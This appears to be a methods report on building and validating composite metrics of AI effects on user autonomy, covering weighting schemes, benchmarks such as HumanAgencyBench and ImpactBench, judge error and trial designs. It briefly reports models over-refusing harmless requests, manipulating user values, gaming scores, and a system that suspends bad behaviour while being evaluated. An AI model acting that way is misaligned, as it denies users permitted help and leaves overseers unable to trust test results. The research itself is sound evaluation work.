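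A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe a family of alternatives, the generalised mean. With weights that add up to 1, it is

Mₚ = (Σ wᵢxᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much compensation the developer allows. At p = 1, the combined score is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum, so only the worst score counts.

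The table applies all three to four models in HumanAgencyBench, with equal weights on the six behaviours.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 54.6 | 48.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 53.4 | 49.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 52.7 | 45.7 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.2 | 39.0 | 23.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest arithmetic mean of all 25 models, mostly because it scores 89.2% on maintaining social boundaries. It scores only 14.5% on avoiding value manipulation. Claude Opus 4.1 overtakes it when the geometric mean is used. When models are ranked by their lowest score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls to fifth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises to second.

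The change occurs because the two means imply different trade-offs between scores. With the arithmetic mean, one more point on value manipulation always raises the combined score as much as one more point on social boundaries. With the geometric mean, the rate of exchange is the ratio of the two scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 14.5 on value manipulation and 89.2 on social boundaries, so one more point on the first raises its combined score as much as about six more on the second. Its developer would therefore gain most by improving the value manipulation score.

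Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.0% on asking clarifying questions, which makes its geometric mean zero regardless of its other scores. Failing to ask questions should not by itself determine the overall score. Zero is not a special case for the minimum, but the minimum ignores five of the six behaviours and is sensitive to error in the sixth.

Unlike the arithmetic mean, both rules also depend on whether high scores are good or bad. Suppose high scores are bad, and one person scores 90 for emotional dependence and 10 for lost skill, while another scores 50 on both. Their arithmetic means are equal, but the geometric mean is 30 for the first person and 50 for the second, so the person with the severe problem appears to have lost less autonomy. The developer has to convert the scores to autonomy retained (10 and 90 for the first person) before multiplying. The first person then retains 30 and the second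 50, as intended. For the same reason, the strictest rule for a scale of harm is the maximum rather than the minimum. Sharma and colleagues in effect use a maximum when they count a conversation if any distortion is moderate or severe.

When da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with 16 other methods on their invented countries, 13 of the 16 gave rankings that correlated with the mean's at between 0.88 and 0.99. The large differences came mainly from countries with very uneven profiles and from methods that took their weights from the data. Uneven profiles are common in AI models, so the choice of method may matter more for them. A developer should use the arithmetic mean only if it would accept more value manipulation in return for firmer social boundaries.

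### Whether the components have to agree

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) seems to rule out composites like the HumanAgencyBench average. The study used answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability while allowing for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Among the 134 models with complete data, a single factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

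Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward models for refusing harmful requests, and ability on the two correlated at 0.89. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it correlated with ability on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77, since strict models tend to refuse both kinds of request.

The researchers then tested how well 25 selected questions could reproduce the models' ranking by average score across the three benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that a higher score meant a stricter model on all three. They conclude that a developer should check that the components are compatible and scored in the same direction before looking for a shorter test, because estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

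But with the reversed average, a model gains points for refusing to answer harmless questions, and one that refused everything would get a perfect score. The average is coherent as a measure of strictness but terrible for judging how well a model serves its users. The original signs were right for that purpose, and the negative correlation is a fact about current models that a developer would want to change.

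"Pointing the same way" can therefore mean that the components rise and fall together, as a reflective scale requires, or only that a higher value is better on each of them, which is enough for a composite. Because a composite's parts aren't interchangeable, it isn't a defect that 25 questions can't represent the whole.

The six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench would fail the reflective test. Across the 25 models, their Cronbach's alpha is about 0.39, and avoiding value manipulation correlates at −0.65 with maintaining social boundaries. Dropping the value manipulation indicator would raise alpha to about 0.57. A developer using a reflective measurement model would be tempted to drop it, but the benchmark would then no longer detect a model that talks users out of their own values.

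Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are still right about the problem with averaging components that conflict. A model can raise its average by refusing more of everything, and the average won't show this. They also point out that using several similar benchmarks gives the same behaviour extra weight, and they ask evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any total. These points hold even if the components don't correlate.

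### Testing the choices

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating the score under other reasonable choices to see what changes. The OECD handbook recommends varying the indicators, their scaling, their weights and the method of combining them, and finding out which choice affects the results most. It also recommends publishing the scores and ranks with bounds that show the effect of these choices.

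In HumanAgencyBench, the choice of grader matters little. When each of the three other language models replaced o3 as grader, the overall ranking of the 20 models correlated at least 0.96 with the original. The weights matter much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 1.2 points when each behaviour has a weight of 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 leads if the weight on maintaining social boundaries drops by less than two percentage points, to just under 15.0%, and the other behaviours share the rest equally. Some people would lower that weight because they think a chatbot sold as a companion is entitled to act like one, so the top place depends on a disputed value judgement.

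The instructions a model receives can also change its score. In 2026 Sturgeon and colleagues gave 600 of the tests to nine newer models under several system prompts. Models averaged 6.5 to 21.1 points higher when told to support the user's autonomy than when told to follow requests directly. The effect was largest for deferring important decisions, at 30.1 points on average, and smallest for correcting misinformation, at 2.8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top two places under every prompt, at least 21 points ahead of the rest, but their order changed. Sonnet led 72.9 to 71.3 with no system prompt, and Opus led 83.2 to 78.6 when told to support autonomy.

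The 21-point gap between these two models and the others is much more reliable than the order of the two. The developer should choose the alternative weightings before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough of them can find one that leaves a favoured ranking intact.

### How ImpactBench reports 809 metrics

Nobody can weigh hundreds of indicators individually by hand. ImpactBench, for example, has 809 metrics, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. A model passes the 460 positive metrics by doing something desirable, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and the 349 negative ones by avoiding something harmful. Each metric has six scenarios, half with a teenage user and half with an adult, and a language model plays the user for up to six turns.

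GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation and agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases used for comparison. That is reasonably good, but Luna was also one of the ten models tested and came second, so adding a judge from another company would have been useful.

The researchers report positive and negative metrics separately. A single pass rate would let helpful behaviour offset harmful behaviour in the same model. The models passed 68.7% of the positive tests but 53.1% of the negative ones, and every model did better on the positive tests. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which passed 59.2% of the positive tests and 29.8% of the negative ones. For learning and skill development, the pass rates were 45.9% on positive tests and 16.3% on negative ones, both the lowest of any area.

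The main results weight every conversation equally, which gives large benchmarks more influence. A Stanford taxonomy of harms supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics, or 31%. If every benchmark is weighted equally instead, the taxonomy counts for 4% of the negative score, the same as a benchmark with only one negative metric. Neither scheme's weights depend much on how harmful the behaviours are.

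The ranking depends on how the benchmarks are weighted and which ones are included. On the negative metrics, Luna is second when every conversation counts equally, but fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, when every benchmark counts equally. On the positive metrics, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Luna by 0.2 points, but leaving out either the Stanford taxonomy or KORA, a benchmark of risks to children, reverses their order.

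A metric can't affect the ranking if every model gets the same score on it, whatever its weight. In a benchmark about AI intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every negative test, so these tests lowered every model's total equally. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the scoring rules before attributing the failures to the models.

ImpactBench has a "nutrition label" for the public, with letter grades. In the published example, Luna gets a B− overall, but a D− for promoting agency and an F for promoting learning. The label is useful because it shows the F as well as the B−, which alone would badly mislead a parent looking for a homework helper.

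### When to publish a profile instead

A profile lists the separate scores without adding them up. It is the better choice when reasonable people would use weights that produce different rankings, as they would for Anthropic and xAI. Adding up the scores would then settle a dispute about values without the reader knowing there was one. In 2026, the United Nations' expert group on alternatives to GDP proposed a dashboard with no overall index, according to da Silva Vieira and colleagues.

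Reporting the indicators separately is also better when the users of a metric have different needs. A school may care mostly about whether a chatbot encourages learning, and a bank about whether it leaves decisions to customers. GLM-5.2 ranks ninth of ten on ImpactBench's positive metrics overall but first on its measure of support for creativity, so a novelist who chose by the overall score would pass over the model that did best on what she wanted.

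Engineers also need the profile to decide what to fix. If a new version's total falls by three points, they can't tell from the total alone whether to retrain it to ask more questions or to stop flattering people. If one failure is so serious that nothing should offset it, the developer should give it its own score and threshold.

A total score is still useful when someone must make a single decision about many cases, such as which of 200 model versions to send for human review. The developer should check whether the same versions score worst under every defensible set of weights. Versions whose ranking depends on the weights can also go to the reviewers, along with their score on each indicator.

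## Validating the metric

Even if the same twenty model versions score worst under every defensible set of weights, they may be no worse for users than the rest. The judge could be oversensitive, or the test conversations could be unlike any that users have. The evidence a developer needs to rule out these problems depends on whether the developer has claimed that the metric is formative or reflective.

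### The evidence each model calls for

| Question | Reflective scale | Formative metric |
|---|---|---|
| Which indicators does it need? | A sample of the construct's effects | Every part or cause in the definition |
| How should they correlate? | As a common factor predicts | In any way, but without near-duplicates |
| Does the score repeat? | Internal consistency and retesting | Retesting |
| Can it compare groups? | Same factors and loadings in each group | Same scoring rules, and the same effects if the weights are estimates |
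| How should it relate to other measures? | Strongly to measures of the same construct, weakly to measures of different ones | As expected to an independent overall measure and to outcomes |
| What if an indicator is missing? | The meaning hardly changes | Part of the construct is missing too |

Psychologists treat a strong correlation between measures of the same construct as convergent evidence, and a weak correlation between measures of different constructs as discriminant evidence. Scores on a dependence scale should correlate more strongly with friends' ratings of dependence than with scores on a test of general anxiety. Random error weakens both correlations. If it makes up 40% of the variance in each measure, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3.

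*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (Muñoz, 2025) recommends validating a formative questionnaire by defining the construct's scope, writing items with experts to cover all of it, checking pilot answers for redundancy, and relating the items to an external measure. Coverage is a common weakness in AI safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for known risks specified in advance. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

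Redundant indicators cause the most trouble when a researcher estimates their weights from data. If two indicators correlate at 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is about 5.3 times (1/(1 − 0.9²)) what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The researcher can then tell roughly how much the pair contributes together, but not how much each indicator contributes. Fixing the weights in advance avoids this problem, but two near-duplicates still count the same loss of autonomy twice.

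Muñoz would keep the indicators that correlate with an external overall measure. A developer who dropped the others could easily repeat the mistake of dropping items to raise Cronbach's alpha. For example, if the overall measure is people's own rating of how free they feel, successful manipulation may not lower that rating, so the rule would remove manipulation from the metric.

Correlating the full score with a score that omits one indicator can also mislead, because the correlation can be high even when part of the construct is missing. In a sum of six uncorrelated indicators with equal variances, dropping one removes a sixth of the construct, but the two scores still correlate at √(5/6), or about 0.91. Looking at the people whose classification changes is a better check. If most of them have lost a skill and nothing else, the shorter metric no longer detects lost skill.

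### Why alpha misleads for composites

Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of indicators and their average correlation. Six indicators with an average correlation of 0.1 have an alpha of 0.6/1.5 = 0.40, which most journals would consider poor. A second set of six with an average correlation of 0.5 has an alpha of 3/3.5 = 0.86. For a reflective scale, this difference is informative about reliability, but for a composite it shows only that the second set of indicators overlaps more.

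Reliability is the share of a score's variance that does not come from random error. Suppose a composite adds six uncorrelated indicators, each with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.6. Each contributes 0.6 of real variance and 0.4 of error. The total variance is 6, of which 3.6 is real, so the composite's reliability is 3.6/6 = 0.6. Its alpha is zero because the indicators are uncorrelated, so someone who relied on alpha would reject a score that is as reliable as each of its indicators.

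A reliability of 0.6 isn't good, though. If the composite has a standard deviation of 10, the error in a single score has a standard deviation of 10 × √0.4, or 6.3 points. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, with a combined standard deviation of 8.9, so Dana's score could easily fall by 9 points in a month when nothing about her had changed. Muñoz describes formative indicators as having no error terms, which is true of the equation, but people's answers still contain error.

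To estimate this error, researchers have to measure the same people again, soon enough that little has changed but late enough that they don't just remember their answers. For ratings of transcripts, they need another rater, and for a benchmark, they need new replies from the same model and a new set of prompts. Averaging four occasions with independent errors would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.86. But repetition can't reveal an error that recurs every time, such as a person's habit of exaggerating their independence.

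### Errors that AI judges add

The judge model is part of the instrument, and replacing it can change the result more than replacing the test questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five safety benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They collected answers to each benchmark's prompts from 13 fairly small open models, then scored every set of answers with every benchmark's scorer (the judge model with its instructions, rubric and scale). This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

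A model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed, compared with 0.099 when only the prompts changed. Scorers mattered more than prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, so the comparison is only suggestive. In one extreme case, the scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. Because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer treated almost any answer as unsafe, it could barely distinguish one model from another.

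Rankings were more stable than rates, at least at the extremes. The safest model ranked among the three least harmful in every combination the researchers compared, while a mid-ranked model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the thirteen places.

Scorers with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics were the most stable across prompts. This favours rubrics that list specific faults, like HumanAgencyBench's. Sturgeon and colleagues found almost the same ranking when they replaced their judge, but they kept the rubric, so they didn't test whether the ranking depends on it.

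Even an accurate judge can badly misestimate the rate of a rare harm. Suppose 800 of a million conversations have severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which is close to the rate in the Claude study. If a judge catches 80% of them, or 640, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000, it will report about 1,640 severe conversations. That is about twice the true number, and 61% of the flags are false. If a new model halves the true number to 400, the judge will report about 1,320, a drop of only a fifth.

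People should check a random sample of the flagged conversations to find what share were flagged correctly, and a sample of those the judge rated just below the threshold, where most of its misses probably are. Collecting more conversations would make the estimated rate more precise but wouldn't correct the judge's errors. Both checks should be repeated for each new model, because a judge's errors depend on the style of the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that learned to apologise before taking over a user's decision might wrongly appear more respectful.

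### Whether a benchmark measures one thing

Safety scores are often named after a single disposition. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, to test whether one such disposition, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain results on HarmBench. Three other datasets on the leaderboard also seemed to measure refusal, but models passed 92% to 94% of those tests on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, 81 models passed 67% of 398 tests.

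The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their best model with one underlying ability gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. It did better in all five random splits of the data.

The copyright tests account for much of the separation. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with recognising danger. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests inside scenarios, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright. Without the copyright tests, separating the other two kinds of request still improved predictions in every split, but only from about 75% to 76%. A single refusal tendency may therefore be a reasonable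 approximation for the rest of the benchmark.

They also checked whether tests worked the same way for different companies' models. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, results still differed by company on 13 tests. When the researchers instead matched models on whichever of the three abilities was relevant to each test, only one of these differences remained. Combining different behaviours into one score had probably made some tests look biased, although the narrower ability estimates may also have absorbed real differences between the companies.

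A single dominant factor can mislead as much as several weak ones. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 language models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that this apparent general ability is a proxy for size. The paper proposes a "structured capabilities model" instead, in which size can influence several abilities and scores can follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Its two largest factors explained 41% and 36%.

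But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size, which is better evidence for the role of size, though much of the correlation remained. The new model also predicted left-out tasks with less error on average than an established method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

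Different tests of validity can also seem to give conflicting results on the same data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that general benchmarks miss, using data from 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The structural test checked whether the work benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not, as the analysis supported only one factor for the whole set. In the predictive test, Zhu left out one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors explained 81% of the variance in the left-out scores, compared with 77% for a simple average.

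The conflict is smaller than it looks. Three factors also predicted the eight general benchmarks better, so the result shows that the set contains more than one dimension, but not that the work benchmarks have a separate one. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, although these fitted worse overall. With 96 cases, the structural test could have detected only a fairly strong second factor, so a developer who finds no separate factor in a sample of this size shouldn't conclude that there is none.

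### What carries over to autonomy metrics

The results about scorers apply at least as strongly to autonomy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how well different benchmarks agreed about the same harm with how well one benchmark's results agreed across different harms. For fraud, the correlation was 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 across harms, so the harm mattered slightly more than the choice of benchmark. For privacy, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's ranking depended mostly on which benchmark was used. Judging whether a chatbot took over someone's decision or just gave good advice depends heavily on context, so it is probably more like judging privacy than judging fraud.

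Hidden common causes could also explain correlations in autonomy metrics. The 25 models in HumanAgencyBench came out over eighteen months, so its developers should check whether scores follow release dates before treating any pattern in the scores as a trait. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variance in the main factor. For people, hours of use could similarly produce the correlations among signs of dependence. If so, those correlations should disappear among people with equal hours.

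The finding that one score depends on several abilities counts only against reflective claims, such as the claim that HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, and not against composites like HumanAgencyBench.

Correlations among models cannot establish the structure of autonomy erosion in people either. The samples are also much smaller than a survey's. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Models from one company resemble one another, so these provide far less information than 32 unrelated cases would.

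### Tests that can reject a single cause

None of these audits tests whether a factor causes anything. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) explain that if everything that affects the indicators does so through a single causal construct, η, and the indicators affect nothing else, then η limits how the indicators can relate to any other variable.

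Suppose unease during outages has a loading of 0.8 on dependence and giving up drafting has a loading of 0.5. Some people receive coaching, which lowers dependence by half a standard deviation. Unease should fall by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 standard deviations and drafting by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each change by its loading gives the same number, and this has to hold for every pair of indicators:

(change in xᵢ) / λᵢ = (change in xⱼ) / λⱼ

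If unease falls by 0.40 and drafting doesn't change, the coaching can't have worked only through dependence. This is the proportionality constraint of the MIMIC model, which researchers can also apply to a purely reflective scale.

The other variable can be something besides a treatment, such as later illness, income or country. Researchers don't have to adjust for confounding, because under the single-cause model a confounder, too, can affect the indicators only through η. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale with death as the other variable and found strong evidence against a single cause.

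They also give a version that doesn't need estimates of the loadings. The equation implies that the ratio between two indicators' changes is always the same. In a trial with no AI, limited AI and unlimited AI, if unease changes twice as much as drafting between the first two conditions, it must also change twice as much between the last two.

Tetrad tests need no outside variable. They check whether the products of correlations r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are equal, as they would be if all four items had a single cause. Suppose items 1 and 2 reflect emotional dependence and items 3 and 4 reflect instrumental dependence, all with loadings of 0.8, and the two kinds of dependence correlate at 0.5. Items of the same kind then correlate at 0.64 and items of different kinds at 0.32. The products are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.10, which rules out a single cause.

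But tetrads can miss a second construct. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) points out that all three products are also equal when three items share one cause and the fourth has another. Each product contains exactly one correlation with the fourth item, so an imperfect correlation between the two causes reduces all three products by the same proportion. A developer needs at least two items for each suspected construct to have a chance of telling them apart.

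Both kinds of test can reject the hypothesis of a single cause but cannot confirm it. A variable unrelated to dependence passes the proportionality test trivially because it leaves every indicator unchanged. A small sample may miss a real violation, and a very large one may detect a violation too small to matter. Rejection doesn't identify the right model, since the indicators might act directly, or there might be several constructs or none. The tests also assume linear relationships. If nearly everyone already drafts their own messages, for example, that item has little room to improve, and the coaching will seem to have no effect on it.

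### What validity consists in

Statistical results support a metric only given some view of what makes a metric valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three such views. On the causal account, which the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Stewart and colleagues applied this standard to HarmBench. No composite can meet this standard, because a composite's indicators alone determine its score.

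Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's nomological account, from 1955, defines a construct by its place in a network of expected relationships. The network for chatbot dependence might link it to more distress during outages and less persistence without AI, but only weakly to finding AI useful. Researchers specify the network, build the tests, and then check whether the scores relate as expected. Freiesleben prefers this account for AI models because it doesn't require proof that a model really possesses something like reasoning.

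A failed prediction is hard to interpret. If high scorers on a dependence scale persist just as long as low scorers when working without AI, the scale may be bad, or dependence may not reduce persistence. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than psychological theory. But the theory of autonomy erosion is also new, so researchers have less reason to trust it over the data. They should at least decide in advance which failed predictions would make them give up the scale.

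Under the argument-based account, validating a metric means checking whether the evidence justifies a particular conclusion from the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides this into four steps: state the conclusion, state the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, a developer might want to conclude that a new model will take over fewer of its users' decisions than the old one. This would follow only if the test conversations resemble real ones, the judge makes similar errors on both models, and neither model was trained on the test. If the developer tested only single messages in English, the conclusion should cover only those.

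Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives little help in working out what a complex construct means. A flawless argument about Dana's questionnaire could leave it unclear whether "dependence" covers someone who relies on AI happily and by choice. The objection is fair for reflective and causal-formative constructs, which need a theory of what they are, but it matters less for a composite, whose definition already lists its parts. Whether a composite suits its purpose is the more pressing question, and the argument-based account addresses it. The two accounts are compatible, and Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the argument-based account as complementary to accounts of what a test measures.

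### A validation plan for a dependence metric

Suppose a research group wants to measure dependence on a chatbot with four indicators: feeling uneasy during outages, asking the chatbot to make decisions, checking with it before speaking in meetings, and no longer writing one's own drafts. The indicators' loadings in a pilot study are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

Before collecting more data, the group writes down what each measurement model predicts and how large a deviation would count against it. Zhu's study shows why this is useful. One hypothesis required the main factor's share to fall by at least 15 percentage points after adjustment for release date. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

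The group then interviews users and clinicians to find signs of dependence that the four indicators miss. It surveys 2,000 users, measures drafting and requests for decisions from the chat logs of those who consent, and measures 300 people again two weeks later. Using logs as well as survey answers makes it less likely that the indicators correlate only because some people agree with every statement.

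Validation also needs a measure of dependence that doesn't use the four indicators. Participants spend a week without the chatbot while an assessor who hasn't seen their scores rates how well they complete ordinary tasks and make decisions. A colleague separately rates the same things.

Finally, the group randomly assigns 1,500 of the users to three equal groups. One carries on as usual, another gets coaching in working and deciding without AI, and the third loses the writing assistant in its mail program but keeps the chatbot. Two months later, everyone repeats the questionnaire and the week without the chatbot. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.12 standard deviations.

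The coaching tests the reflective model. If the model is right and the coaching lowers unease by 0.40, drafting should improve by 0.25. An improvement of only 0.02 would refute the claim that these indicators reflect a single dependence, as long as drafting had room to improve. Removing the writing assistant is a poor test of the model because it changes one indicator directly, as a painkiller can lower a fever without curing the infection.

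A trial in which people have to write their own emails again is a good test of the causal-formative model. If giving up drafting causes dependence, these people should cope better in the week without the chatbot. Suppose the group has decided that an improvement below 0.2 standard deviations would be too small to matter. An estimate of 0.03, with an upper limit of 0.15, would then refute the claim that giving up drafting is an important cause of dependence, at least over two months. The group would first have to check that people wrote their emails themselves and didn't paste them in from the chatbot. To reject the whole model, the group would need similar trials for the other three indicators, or evidence that the four indicators don't affect the assessor's and the colleague's ratings in the same proportions.

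| Model | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Coaching changes all four indicators in proportion to their loadings | One indicator changes far less or far more than its loading implies |
| Causal-formative | Changing an indicator changes how well people cope without the chatbot | Changes in the indicators have no worthwhile effect on coping |
| Composite | The total identifies people who will struggle without the chatbot | High scorers struggle no more than others, or their scores don't repeat |

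A trial can refute the group's claim about the composite's use, but not its definition, because the group may add up whatever indicators it likes. The group should therefore also specify how many people in the top tenth must struggle for the claim to hold, and how many may leave the top tenth when it drops an indicator or changes the weights within reasonable limits.

More than one model can fit the results. For example, coaching might change all four indicators in proportion, and writing unaided might also reduce dependence. Causation would then run in both directions, and a network model would be worth trying. If only the composite fits, the group can use the total to find people who need help, but it should call the total a count of four changes rather than a measurement of dependence.

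## Interpreting and using the scores

If coaching lowers people's average total on the four-indicator questionnaire, they may have become less dependent, changed one habit that the questionnaire counts, or only started answering differently. Health researchers face the same ambiguity whenever a treatment changes patients' scores.

### What an intervention does to a score

*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) uses causal diagrams to compare two health questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine items on symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, and researchers usually treat it as reflective. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Franklin and colleagues find a formative model more plausible for the EQ-5D, because quality of life summarises these five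 dimensions rather than causing them. Their formative model has no error term, so it is a composite.

A trial might use the PHQ-9 to compare cognitive behavioural therapy with counselling. If the PHQ-9 is reflective, the difference in total scores estimates the effect on depression only when the treatments change people's answers solely by changing their depression. This assumption, called an exclusion restriction, would fail if the therapy reduced overeating without relieving depression. A patient whose appetite score fell from 3 to 1 would then have a total two points lower but be just as depressed. The risk is greatest for items that reflect several conditions. By contrast, Franklin and colleagues find it hard to imagine hopelessness changing independently of depression.

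A therapy that relieves only anxiety improves the EQ-5D score by definition. But, like any composite, the score can improve even if another dimension gets worse. Without random assignment, researchers also have to adjust for whatever confounds the effect on each dimension.

Suppose a developer stops its chatbot from acting like a friend and makes it deliver finished work sooner. In a randomised trial, the redesign lowers emotional reliance by 0.4 standard deviations and raises offloading by 0.3. If both indicators reflected a single underlying dependence, a change in dependence would move them in the same direction. Under that model, the redesign must have affected at least one indicator directly, so the average change of −0.05 is not evidence that dependence fell.

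On a composite with equal weights, the same −0.05 is a small improvement. If offloading counts twice as much as emotional reliance, the change is (−0.4 + 2 × 0.3)/3, or about +0.07, so the redesign made things worse. Both calculations are correct, so the developer has to justify the choice of weights.

In a causal-formative model, whether dependence rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. If each point of emotional reliance raises dependence by 0.2 and each point of offloading raises it by 0.5, then a 0.4-point fall in emotional reliance and a 0.3-point rise in offloading change dependence by 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.07. A week without the chatbot would test that prediction.

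The timing of measurement also matters, because one component can affect another. Franklin and colleagues describe anxiety limiting people's usual activities, which then affects their self-care. Similarly, people who stop confiding in a chatbot may open it less often and eventually offload less work to it. A two-week trial would record the rise in offloading but miss the later fall.

### When the score becomes a target

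Suppose a benchmark gives models credit for telling users "this is your decision", because models that respect autonomy tend to say it. A developer then trains its model to add the phrase to every reply. If the phrase was a reflective indicator, the model's tendency to take over decisions may not have changed, and the phrase no longer helps to detect that tendency. In a formative composite that includes the phrase as a component, the score has improved by definition, and the benchmark should not have counted the phrase.

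The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, covers this problem. Developers who sign it agree to report the limitations of their safety measures, including cases where training on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify.

A model can also be trained on the same guidelines used to score it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5's October version was rated 97% compliant, compared with 50% for the August version, a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians found only 42% fewer undesired answers, but they compared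 the October version with an older model, GPT-4o. The model may have learned the guides better than it learned what clinicians care about, or GPT-4o may have been better than the August version. Clinicians would have to rate all three models to settle this, and even then they would disagree fairly often, since their agreement with one another ranged from 71% to 77%.

A compensatory total gives developers an incentive to improve whichever component is easiest to raise. Suppose a model scores 50 on each of three components, and the developer wants an average of 60. Adding one line to the system prompt might raise the score for social boundaries to 80, which is enough to reach that average. Making the model manipulate less could take months of retraining and reduce engagement somewhat, so the developer has little reason to do it.

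A floor of 55 on each component would block that shortcut. But test results contain random error, so a developer can still pass by repeating the test. If a model's true score is 52 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, the model has about a 16% chance of reaching 55 on one run and a 40% chance of reaching it at least once in three. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and require scores to exceed the floor by a set margin.

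Reporting scores separately lets outsiders see changes that an average would hide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists results by category. Between August and October, the score for emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, while the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. The average of twelve categories, including these two, rose from 74.1% to 87.7%. The drop in the extremism score is small and may be due to chance, but the same average could have hidden a much larger one.

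Developers can also hold some indicators out of training. All the items on a reflective scale measure the same construct, so if only the trained items improve, training probably changed the scores on those items and not the construct. The components of a formative composite can vary independently, so a held-out measure of flattery can't show whether a model has learned to game the test of brand bias. Each component therefore needs its own unseen prompts, and preferably its own judge. Those prompts and judges are no longer held out once a developer uses their results to choose between versions of the model.

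Hidden tests won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that suspends its bad behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Developers should therefore compare test scores with ratings of real conversations.

### Rates of rare events

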